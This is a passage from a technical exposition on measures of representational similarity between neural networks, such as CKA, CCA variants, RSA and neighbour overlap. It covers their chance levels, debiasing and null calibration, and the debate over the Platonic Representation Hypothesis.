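| Mean squared canonical correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | All directions equally, including noise |
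| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after normalising | No | High-variance directions, less steeply than CKA |
| Neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | No | The closest inputs |

### One pair of representations, seven scores

Consider four inputs and three columns of values across them:

- p = (½, ½, −½, −½)
- q = (½, −½, ½, −½)
- r = (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each column has mean 0 and length 1, and no two of them are correlated. Let X have the columns 10p and q, and let Y have the columns 10p and r. The two representations share a strong coordinate, but their second coordinates are unrelated. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 10 × 10 = 100, and both XᵀX and YᵀY are diag(100, 1). So

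CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999

If the strong coordinate is p instead of 10p, all variances are equal and the score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The other measures give quite different results for the same pairs.

| Measure | X = (10p, q), Y = (10p, r) | X = (p, q), Y = (p, r) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.5 |
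| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes angle (0° is a perfect match) | 8° | 60° |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Overlap of the two nearest neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SVCCA scores 1 in the first case because the strong coordinate alone holds 99.01% of the variance, so the method discards the other one before the comparison. RSA is low because it uses the ranks of the distances, so the difference between 10 and 10.05 counts as much as the difference between 1 and 10. In a large dataset with widely spread distances, the weak coordinate would reorder few pairs, and RSA would also be close to 1.

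Suppose the task is to separate the first and third inputs from the second and fourth. On X, a linear probe can do this using the second coordinate. On Y, each group occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle, so no straight line separates them. CKA can therefore be 0.9999 even when one representation has lost all the information that a linear probe could use for the task.

This also happens in trained networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Ding and colleagues removed low-variance principal components from representations. Probes became significantly less accurate, but CKA barely changed.

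The best evidence for CKA comes from a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another and counted how often it was in the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for PWCCA and 10.6% for mean squared canonical correlation. Guessing would give about 10%. On transformers, however, all the measures did better than chance, and mean squared canonical correlation did slightly better than most.

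The test shows that high-variance directions identify a layer well, but later layers may also use information outside those directions. A high CKA is therefore good evidence that two layers have the same broad geometry, but weak evidence that a particular probe would work on both.

### Changing CKA without changing the network's function

CKA can also be low when nothing important differs. For example, if we multiply the second column of X = (p, q) by 10, the next layer can undo the change exactly. Every canonical correlation between the original and the stretched copy is still 1, but their CKA is 0.71.

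Davari and colleagues prove a more general result for shifts. Keep a share s of the inputs where they are and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

s / (1 − s) × ‖m‖² / L² × √PR

where m is the average vector of the inputs that stayed, L² is the average squared length of all the vectors, and PR is the participation ratio of the original cloud. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, its output does not change at all. If the two groups are linearly separable, one can also choose a direction parallel to the boundary, so that the same classifier separates them with the same margin.

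Moving a single outlier is a special case, because after centring it is the same as moving all the other inputs the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier that started at a typical length, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 vectors have not moved relative to one another.

The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen. In the same example, moving it 45 times the typical length, in a direction that the other inputs do not use, lowers CKA only to 0.71. But dominant inputs do occur in practice. Earlier researchers had noticed that the later layers of very large networks all had high CKA with one another, and in 2022 Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a few dominant data points with shared characteristics. An outlier raises the score if it appears in both representations and lowers it if it appears in only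 one.

Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers a network's CKA values while barely changing its behaviour. They conclude that CKA is easy to manipulate in many cases. This is a problem for anyone who uses a CKA threshold as a pass mark, and it suggests checking the largest vectors before interpreting an unexpected score.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025) met the same problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they tried to make a second network solve a task differently from a first by penalising its similarity to the first. If the penalty used CKA, the second network could lower it by copying the first network's solution and adding strong, irrelevant activity in its spare coordinates. They show that when this activity is strong noise with very many dimensions, CKA is at most about √(k/P)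 for k shared variables and P samples. With 2 variables and 200 samples, the limit is about 0.1, even though both networks contain the same 2 variables.

They claim that RSA also falls towards zero, but their derivation does not support this for the version they use, the cosine between tables of squared distances. Their final expression is the mean of the squared distances divided by the root mean square of those squared distances, which does not shrink as samples are added. It is about 0.71 for two normally distributed variables. Their conclusion does hold for the traditional rank correlation, because the noise would then determine the order of the distances. To close the loophole, Qian and Pehlevan penalised how well the second network's activity linearly predicts the first's, which added noise cannot hide.

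Intermediate CKA values are hard to interpret even if no one has manipulated them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer and tests whether the combined network still works. It concludes that CKA's numerical values "do not carry any intuitive meaning". On artificial inputs built to share one network's representations, much like the metamers described earlier, CKA could differ greatly from the functional similarity measured by stitching. Unrelated representations can also score well above zero by chance, so a CKA of 0.6 means little on its own.

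### Do a word's neighbours survive retraining?

Researchers first studied stability across training runs in word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector and preceded today's language models. The usual measure is neighbour stability, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that remain after retraining. This is neighbour overlap with k = 10 between two runs of the same method.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, illustrate neighbour overlap with the word "international". They trained word2vec, a small network that learns word vectors by predicting nearby words, three times on arts articles from the New York Times, changing only the random start. They then compared the word's ten nearest neighbours across runs. The three pairs of runs shared 4, 3 and 5 neighbours, giving an average overlap, or stability,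 of 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists. Someone using these neighbours to study cultural associations would have drawn partly different conclusions from each run.

Rare words were unstable, but so were many words that occurred 100 to 200 times, and stability varied widely among words of medium frequency. To explain this, Wendlandt and colleagues fitted a regression to 2,521 words across several datasets and algorithms, which accounted for 30.1% of the variation in stability. The features with the largest weights described where a word first appears in the training text, so the researchers concluded that the order of the training data is important. But leaving out these features reduced the explained variation only to 29.1%, so position adds little to what the other features already predict.

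These results come from small corpora and old methods, so the percentages do not apply to current models. But the same problem could arise whenever someone interprets a neighbour list from a single training run.

### From changed geometry to changed predictions

An unstable neighbour list may not matter to an engineer if the final predictions stay the same. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, therefore measured the share of predictions that change when one retrains an embedding and the classifier on top of it. They trained embeddings on copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, each with about 4.5 billion tokens. They also found that 1% more training data could change 15% of the predictions in a sentiment task.

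Leszczynski and colleagues used Procrustes analysis to rotate each 2018 embedding onto its 2017 counterpart before comparing them, because early experiments suggested that this reduces disagreement. Stability increased with embedding size, then levelled off. Doubling the memory per word, by using more coordinates or more bits per coordinate, reduced disagreement by 1.3 percentage points on average.

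To link geometry and predictions, they introduced the eigenspace instability measure. Suppose we fit a linear regression from the representations X to a list of labels y, one per input. The columns of X span a subspace of all possible label lists, and the fitted predictions are the projection of y onto it. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of that subspace, the predictions are UUᵀy. A retrained embedding with basis Ũ predicts ŨŨᵀy instead. For random labels with mean zero and covariance Σ, the expected squared difference between the two sets of predictions, divided by the expected squared length of y, is

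EI = tr((UUᵀ − ŨŨᵀ)² Σ) / tr(Σ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the eigenspace instability, so for linear regression it equals the expected change in predictions on the training inputs exactly.

The covariance Σ specifies which labels matter. For X = (10p, q) and Y = (10p, r), the difference UUᵀ − ŨŨᵀ is qqᵀ − rrᵀ. If the labels are always proportional to p, the instability is 0, because both embeddings predict them perfectly. If they are always proportional to q, the instability is 1, because X predicts them perfectly and Y predicts 0 for every input. The factor of 10 doesn't affect either result.

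In practice nobody knows the labels of all future tasks, so Leszczynski and colleagues chose Σ = (EEᵀ)^α + (ẼẼᵀ)^α, where E and Ẽ are the largest embeddings from the two years. They set α to 3 because that value gave the best correlations on validation data. This weights directions by the cube of their variance. If X and Y serve as E and Ẽ, the strong coordinate gets a million times the weight of the weak ones, and the instability is 0.000001. The practical version is therefore even less sensitive to a low-variance direction than CKA is.

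It still worked well on the tasks tested. The table gives the range of rank correlations between each distance measure and the share of predictions that changed, across two sentiment datasets, one name-finding task, and three embedding algorithms.

| Measure of change between two embeddings | Rank correlation with changed predictions |
|---|---|
| Eigenspace instability | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| 1 − overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.74 to 0.92 |
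| Average cosine distance after Procrustes alignment | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| Difference between the two Gram matrices, ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ | −0.40 to 0.56 |

Neighbour overlap had the higher correlation in six of the nine combinations, although no theorem links it to predictions. The raw difference between Gram matrices did worst, perhaps because it grows with the size of the vectors, which varied across the embeddings. The theorem covers only linear regression, but the name-finding task used a more complex network.

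### More coordinates do not always mean more stability

Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, examined retraining on a much larger scale. A node embedding gives one vector to each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network or a user in a social network. The researchers tested five embedding methods on seven real datasets, using vectors of 4 to 4,096 coordinates, and ran nearly every combination 30 times. Including runs on artificial graphs, they produced more than 150,000 embeddings.

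They compared the runs with four representational measures:

- Aligned cosine similarity rotates one embedding onto the other with Procrustes analysis and averages the cosines between matching nodes.
- Distance correlation centres both tables of pairwise similarities or distances, takes the cosine between them, and then the square root. With inner products it would be the square root of linear CKA.
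- Jaccard similarity, which Cain also used, divides the shared neighbours by all neighbours on either list.
- Second-order cosine similarity takes all neighbours on either list, records each one's cosine with the node in both runs, and computes the cosine between the two lists of cosines.

Four functional measures compared the predictions of classifiers trained on the embeddings. Disagreement is the share of nodes that get different classes in two runs, and the stable core is the share that get the same class in all runs. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the predicted probabilities instead of the classes. Normalised disagreement rescales disagreement D between the lowest and highest values that the two error rates e and e′ allow:

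normalised disagreement = (D − |e − e′|) / (min(e + e′, 1) − |e − e′|)

The effect of adding coordinates depended on the method and the measure. The table shows the most common patterns, with many exceptions on individual datasets.

| Method | Jaccard similarity | Second-order cosine | Aligned cosine | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | Rises to a high plateau | Rises towards 1 | High throughout | Falls |
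| ASNE | Rises to a high plateau | Rises towards 1 | Falls, then recovers | Falls |
| DGI | Rises, sometimes only slightly | Rises towards 1 | Fairly high, often dips at large sizes | Falls |
| GraphSAGE | Rises to a low peak, then falls | Rises to a low peak, then falls | Rises, then falls | Falls, then rises slightly |
| VERSE | Low, with a peak at medium sizes | Rises to a high plateau | Falls, then partly recovers | Falls, then rises |

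Even the two neighbour measures disagreed, with second-order cosine usually close to 1 and Jaccard similarity hardly ever so. Much of the gap arises because second-order cosine is close to 1 for any two lists of similar positive numbers. If a node's cosines with three neighbours are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in one run and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the next, the order has reversed, but the second-order cosine is still 0.98. A value of 0.95 is therefore not evidence of stable neighbours.

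Normalising the disagreement removed most of its pattern. Suppose adding coordinates reduces both the error rate of each run and the disagreement between runs from 40% to 10%. The highest possible disagreement then falls from 80% to 20%, so normalised disagreement stays at 0.5. Some of the apparent gain in stability may therefore be a gain in accuracy, since two classifiers that are nearly always right can rarely disagree.

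Jensen-Shannon divergence was very low throughout and showed no recurring trend. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that predicted classes can change even when probabilities are stable because some cases lie near the decision boundary. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 in one run and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next, the predicted class changes, but the divergence is only about 0.0002.

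Disagreement changed more like the neighbour measures than like the global ones. This fits the word-embedding results, where neighbour overlap also tracked changes in predictions well. In both studies, however, the evidence is only that the trends are similar, and rising embedding quality could improve both neighbours and predictions.

The number of coordinates that gave the most stable results was often higher or lower than the number that gave the most accurate ones. For node2vec, ASNE and DGI, accuracy usually levelled off while stability was still changing, so someone who needs reproducible neighbours might choose more coordinates than accuracy alone would justify. Among artificial graphs, larger ones generally needed more coordinates before node2vec, ASNE and VERSE became stable. Schumacher and colleagues tuned the training settings at 128 coordinates and reused them for every other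 number, so unsuitable settings may explain some of the instability at the smallest and largest numbers, although the overall trends held in a check on one dataset.

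## How much of a similarity score is chance?

Adding coordinates can also raise the similarity score of two unrelated representations. To interpret a score, we therefore need to know the chance level, which is the average score of such pairs.

### Why unrelated clouds resemble each other

Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices with one row per input, and all their entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each of the n diagonal entries of the Gram matrix XXᵀ is the squared length of a row, which is close to d. The other roughly n² entries are inner products of different rows, so they average 0 and their squares average d. The same is true of YYᵀ.

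CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the diagonal ones are always positive and add up to about nd². The squared norm of each Gram matrix is about nd² + n²d, so

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 coordinates, two unrelated clouds score about 0.5, and the score falls to about 0.09 if the number of inputs rises to 10,000. If there are many more coordinates than inputs, the score approaches 1, because unrelated vectors in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. Both clouds then have nearly the same shape, with every point about equally far from every other.

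*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for clouds of unequal width that amounts to the geometric mean of the two chance levels. The paper compares a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns, and the formula's value rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

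When coordinates are correlated, the participation ratio of the cloud replaces d in the calculation, which lowers the chance level. A layer with 1,000 coordinates but a participation ratio of 25 has a chance level of about 25/1,025, or 0.02, on 1,000 inputs. Two layers of the same width can therefore have very different chance levels.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that width also inflates the scores of related representations. In their model, each coordinate of X has a correlation of ρ with the matching coordinate of Y, and CKA would be ρ² with unlimited inputs. With n inputs and width d, it is about (nρ² + d) / (n + d). If ρ² is 0.25 and n and d are both 1,000, the score is about 0.625, which is 2.5 times the true value.

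### Chance levels of the other measures

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If Y is unrelated to X, an input's k nearest neighbours in Y are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of its k nearest neighbours in X is among them with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.01, whatever the number of coordinates.

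The average overlap also varies little by chance. In this example, the overlap for a single input has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the inputs were independent, the average over all 1,000 would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so an average overlap of 0.02 would be far above chance.

In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the chance level of RSA stayed near zero at every width, since the average correlation between unrelated lists is zero. Procrustes similarity rose with width, much as CKA did. PWCCA approached its maximum once there were about as many coordinates as inputs. SVCCA hardly changed, because it first reduces both representations to a few dimensions.

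### Removing the diagonal

Since the diagonal of the Gram matrix causes the inflation, one can leave it out. This is the idea behind debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in a later version of their paper. Let K and L be the two Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The overlap between them is

H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) − (2/(n − 2)) **1**ᵀKL**1** + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] / (n(n − 3))

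The first term compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two perform the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). It is close to zero for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the difference on brain recordings from people looking at photographs, made with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and MEG, which measures magnetic fields. They compared the recordings with two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, using 720 photographs for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the network's vector for a different photograph.

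With ordinary CKA, shuffling the recordings lowered the fMRI scores only slightly and left the MEG scores unchanged. Scores rose from layer to layer even for shuffled recordings, so someone without this control might have concluded that later layers are more like the brain. Debiased CKA was zero for all shuffled recordings. For correctly paired recordings, it was slightly positive with fMRI and showed no alignment with MEG.

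Debiased CKA can err in the opposite direction when an experiment records only a few of many neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates the true similarity by a factor of about

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) )

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. In one of their simulations, the two populations were perfectly aligned, with a participation ratio of 300, and they sampled 200 neurons from each. The formula gives a debiased CKA of 0.40 instead of 1.

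The cause is again a set of products that are always positive. The denominator compares a representation with itself, so it includes the product of each recorded neuron with itself, and these products make it too large. The numerator compares different neurons, so it has no such excess. Chun and colleagues' estimator also removes these self-products, and it recovered the true value of 1 even from small samples of neurons.

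Their correction suits electrode recordings from a brain better than layers of a network, where one can usually record every coordinate. Gröger and colleagues tested it on simulated point clouds with a shared signal plus noise, and found that it stayed near its maximum while debiased CKA gave much lower values. They treat this as a failure to correct for width, but the two estimators may be estimating different quantities. Noise that is independent from neuron to neuron averages out over an unlimited population, so the true similarity of the full populations could be close to 1.

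### Reporting the best layer

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This inflates the result further, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the chance level. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 pairs, which raises this to 3.2.

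Neighbouring layers are similar, so there are fewer independent comparisons than layer pairs, but taking the maximum still biases the score upward. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each and eight times as many coordinates as inputs. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers. When they corrected each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, some inflation remained because the correction didn't account for the selection.

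### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate the number that the researcher finally reports. Their procedure, null calibration, has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair and take the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and compute the maximum again. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Sort the real and shuffled maxima together and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
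4. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1, and unrelated models score above zero at most 5% of the time. In the earlier example with ρ² = 0.25, the raw CKA was 0.625. Shuffling removes the correlation, so the shuffled scores lie very close to 0.5. The calibrated score is then (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the true value.

For a single pair of layers, calibrated CKA and debiased CKA agreed closely in the simulations. But calibration works for any measure, including neighbour overlap, and for any way of selecting layers. It also uses the actual representations, so it doesn't require assuming normal distributions or estimating a participation ratio. It adds little computation. For CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card, because shuffling only rearranges an existing Gram matrix.

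The guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. If a dataset contains many frames from each of a few videos, ordinary shuffling separates frames from the same video and underestimates the chance level. The shuffle then has to move whole videos or reorder frames only within each video.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one works with pictures and another with text. As part of their evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the representations. The language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models.

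More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so their width and the search over more layers could have produced such trends. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with null calibration. They used the same kind of data and paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models from five families, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which gave 204 pairs. The ratio of coordinates to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For unrelated clouds that are equally wide and spread evenly in all directions, the chance level of CKA would be 0.16 at a ratio of 0.19 and 0.89 at a ratio of 8.

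The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend largely disappeared in the global measures but hardly changed in shared neighbours. Video and text showed the same pattern, although neighbour overlap increased with language model size only when the video encoder was large. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

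The global measures still found some agreement, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, but it became doubtful that agreement grows with capability. The correlation of 0.45 is positive, but the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.45 would be compatible with anything from a slight decline to a strong rise.

Gröger and colleagues also conclude that the models do not agree on local distances. They used a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of two vectors with exp(−distance² / 2σ²), which is close to zero unless the vectors are near each other. With σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1 for all models, but calibrated scores were about zero. This σ may have been too small to detect agreement, since it gives two points 0.5 apart a similarity of only 0.000004. If most neighbours are at least that far apart, both models'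 similarity matrices have ones on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, whatever the distances are. With σ = 0.5, agreement was above chance.

### Which points are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the reanalysis had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which points are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The difference between the two measures' results could therefore come from scale or from the use of numerical similarities.

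You et al. separate these in a two-by-two design. At the local scale, they compare which inputs are neighbours, then also how far apart those neighbours are. At the global scale, they do the same with the minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. To build it, one goes through all pairs of inputs from the closest to the farthest and adds a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. The spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that the trees of two representations have in common.

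Suppose one network places inputs a, b, c and d on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. The tree links a to b, b to c, and c to d. A second network places them at 0, 5, 6 and 8. Its links are the same, so the overlap is 1, even though the gap between a and b has gone from the shortest to the longest. A third network swaps b and c, so its links are a to c, c to b, and b to d. It shares only the link between b and c with the first network, so their overlap is 1/3. By chance, two trees on n inputs share about 2/n of their links, which is 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

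To bring in distances, You and colleagues give each shared link a weight of

exp( −|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ )

Here D₁ and D₂ are the lengths of the link in the two representations, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that representation. The tolerance τ (unrelated to the calibration threshold) sets how closely the lengths must agree. If one is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. Neighbours get weights in the same way.

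They applied this to the same 1,024 picture-caption pairs and 204 model pairs, with null calibration throughout. Neighbour and spanning-tree overlap were both significant for every model pair and generally grew with model size. The next table shows the results when they also required distances to agree. In each cell, the first figure is for neighbours and the second is for the spanning tree. The correlations are rank correlations computed within model families and then averaged.

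| Tolerance τ | Share of the original score that remains | Correlation with language-model size | Correlation with vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100%, 100% | 0.91, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| 1 | 86%, 83% | 0.74, 0.65 | 0.78, 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 39%, 35% | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 5.8%, 5.5% | 0.27, 0.35 | 0.62, 0.59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08%, 0.23% | 0.29, 0.13 | 0.36, −0.17 |

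The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so You and colleagues rely on the correlations, which would stay the same if every score shrank by the same factor. All four declines between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001 were statistically significant. They conclude that models converge at both scales on which points are related, and much less on how far apart the points are. The same pattern appeared with cosine similarities, with a different distance measure, and in 143 pairings of a language model with a video or image model.

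The claim about global structure is weaker than it sounds. The spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of its 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. If the inputs form two distant clusters, only one link crosses the gap, so two models could arrange their clusters quite differently and still have almost the same tree. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long, and argue that the tree is global because it connects every point. But across the 204 pairs, spanning-tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.97, as expected if both mainly measured local structure.

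The evidence on distances is also mixed. At τ = 0.0001, two lengths that differ by 0.1% get a weight of 0.00005, so a few near-exact coincidences may determine the score, and the correlations could fall because the scores are noisy. With a tolerance of 0.1, which is a fairer test, the correlation with language-model size drops by half or more, while the correlation with vision-model size falls much less. The averages also come from families of only three to five models. Distances seem to converge less than neighbours as language models grow, but the difference is much less clear for vision models.

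*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects more broadly that the competing hypotheses rest on measures of different strength, applied to different layers, with different calibration and numbers of inputs and neighbours. The paper proposes describing what two models share by all the criteria they meet, rather than by a single score.

### What shuffling cannot remove

Shuffling tests whether two representations have any relationship at all, but two networks given the same inputs can be related for uninteresting reasons, such as both responding to image brightness.

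Two networks can have a high similarity score without any training. Suppose two linear networks, each with random weights and d coordinates, process the same large set of pictures. Random linear maps to many coordinates roughly preserve distances, so both networks copy the geometry of the pixels. Their CKA is about d / (d + P), where P is the participation ratio of the pictures. If P is 25 and d is 1,000, the CKA is about 0.98. Shuffling breaks the pairing and brings the score close to zero, so nearly all of this similarity remains after calibration. The networks do share this geometry, but it comes from the pixels and not from learning.

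Gröger and colleagues report the opposite result. They found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when unrelated random networks received the same Gaussian noise as input. For linear networks, the formula gives a value near zero only if the inputs vary in many more directions than the networks have coordinates. Most of the variation in photographs is usually in a few directions, so the result probably doesn't carry over to them.

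*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) offers a partial remedy. It computes the similarities between the raw inputs, uses regression to remove their effect from each representation's similarity matrix, and compares what is left with CKA or RSA. This corrects for similarity in pixels, but not for a shared feature that pixel distances don't capture. It is also hard to apply when comparing pictures with captions, which have no common input space.

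Broad topics can also raise neighbour overlap. Suppose 1,000 inputs belong to 20 topics of 50 inputs each, and two models both separate the topics but arrange the inputs within each topic independently. An input's ten nearest neighbours then all come from the 49 others in its topic, so the expected overlap is 10/49, or 0.20. Shuffling all the inputs gives a chance level of 0.01, which leaves the calibrated score at about 0.2. Shuffling only within topics raises the chance level to 0.20 and lowers the calibrated score to about zero, because the models agree only on the topics.

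With a million inputs in the same 20 topics, the overlap would be only 10/49,999, or 0.0002. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the Wikipedia set from 1,024 to a million inputs, kept the number of neighbours small, and found a much weaker link between a language model's capability and its alignment with vision models. Agreement on broad topics could explain the stronger link in the smaller set, because the ten nearest of 1,024 inputs may share little more than a topic, whereas the ten nearest of a million are usually much more alike.

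*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend with capability continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. It also compares the scores with those of other model pairs, a more demanding baseline than shuffling. Separately trained vision and language models sometimes matched each other better than the two halves of models trained to align pictures with text, but they were far less similar than two models trained on the same kind of data.

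## Does the geometry survive when coordinates are removed?

The tools for comparing two networks can also compare two parts of one representation. If a network spreads the weekday loop over thousands of coordinates, any large random subset of them still traces a loop with the days in the same order. If the loop lies in only two coordinates, deleting one flattens it to a line, and deleting both removes it. This matters to anyone who prunes a network or trains a probe on some of its neurons.

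### Comparing two halves of one representation

In *Geometric Stability*, Raju measures this with feature-split stability, which he calls Shesha. It needs neither labels nor a second network:

1. Divide the d coordinates at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute a cosine dissimilarity matrix for the n inputs from the coordinates in A, and another from those in B.
3. Take the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of distances, as in representational similarity analysis.
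4. Repeat this for 30 random splits and average the correlations.

In symbols,

S(X) = average over splits (A, B) of ρ( D(X_A), D(X_B) )

where X_A holds the columns of X that belong to A, D is the cosine dissimilarity matrix and ρ is the rank correlation. A score of 1 means that both halves always put the pairs of inputs in the same order. A score near 0 means that the order in one half is no guide to the order in the other. Thirty splits are enough for a steady result. When Raju drew a new set of 30 for each of 15 image models, the score changed by only 0.005 on average.

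Reordering the coordinates or multiplying them all by the same number leaves S unchanged, but a rotation can change it, as Raju shows with a small example. Let u = (1, 1, −1, −1) and v = (1, −1, 1, −1) be two patterns of values across four inputs, and let X have the columns 2u, v, 2u, v. There are three ways to split the four columns into pairs. Rotating the first and third columns into each other turns them into −0.4u and 2.8u.

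| Split | Halves before rotation | Correlation | Halves after rotation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | (2u, v) and (2u, v) | 1 | (−0.4u, v) and (2.8u, v) | 0.5 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | (2u, v) and (v, 2u) | 1 | (−0.4u, v) and (v, 2.8u) | 0.5 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 4 | (2u, 2u) and (v, v) | −0.5 | (−0.4u, 2.8u) and (v, v) | −0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | | 0.17 |

Rotations don't change the Gram matrix, so the CKA between the two versions is exactly 1. But in the first two splits, distances now depend mostly on v in one half and on u in the other, so the halves agree less.

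The effect can be much larger. Raju also generated 200 inputs from five hidden variables, mixed these into 64 coordinates and added slight noise. This representation scored 0.903. Rotating it into its principal axes lowered the score to −0.008 without changing any of its distances.

### The score rewards redundancy

We should expect a near-zero score in principal axes, whatever the data. Principal components are uncorrelated, so if the cloud is centred, X_AᵀX_B is zero for every split. The entrywise product of the two halves' Gram matrices then sums to zero. Its diagonal entries are positive, so the entries for different inputs must have a negative sum. If the score used inner products and ordinary correlation instead of cosine distances and ranks, the agreement between the halves would always be slightly negative.

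In other orientations, the score depends on how many directions the cloud uses. Suppose the principal directions have no special relation to the coordinates. For two given inputs, the inner product in half A is half the full inner product plus some error e. In half B it is half the full inner product minus e, because the two halves must add up to the whole. Across pairs of inputs, the variance of the full inner product is proportional to 1/P, where P is the participation ratio, and the variance of the error is proportional to 1/d. The correlation between the halves is therefore about

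(1/P − 1/d) / (1/P + 1/d) = (d − P) / (d + P)

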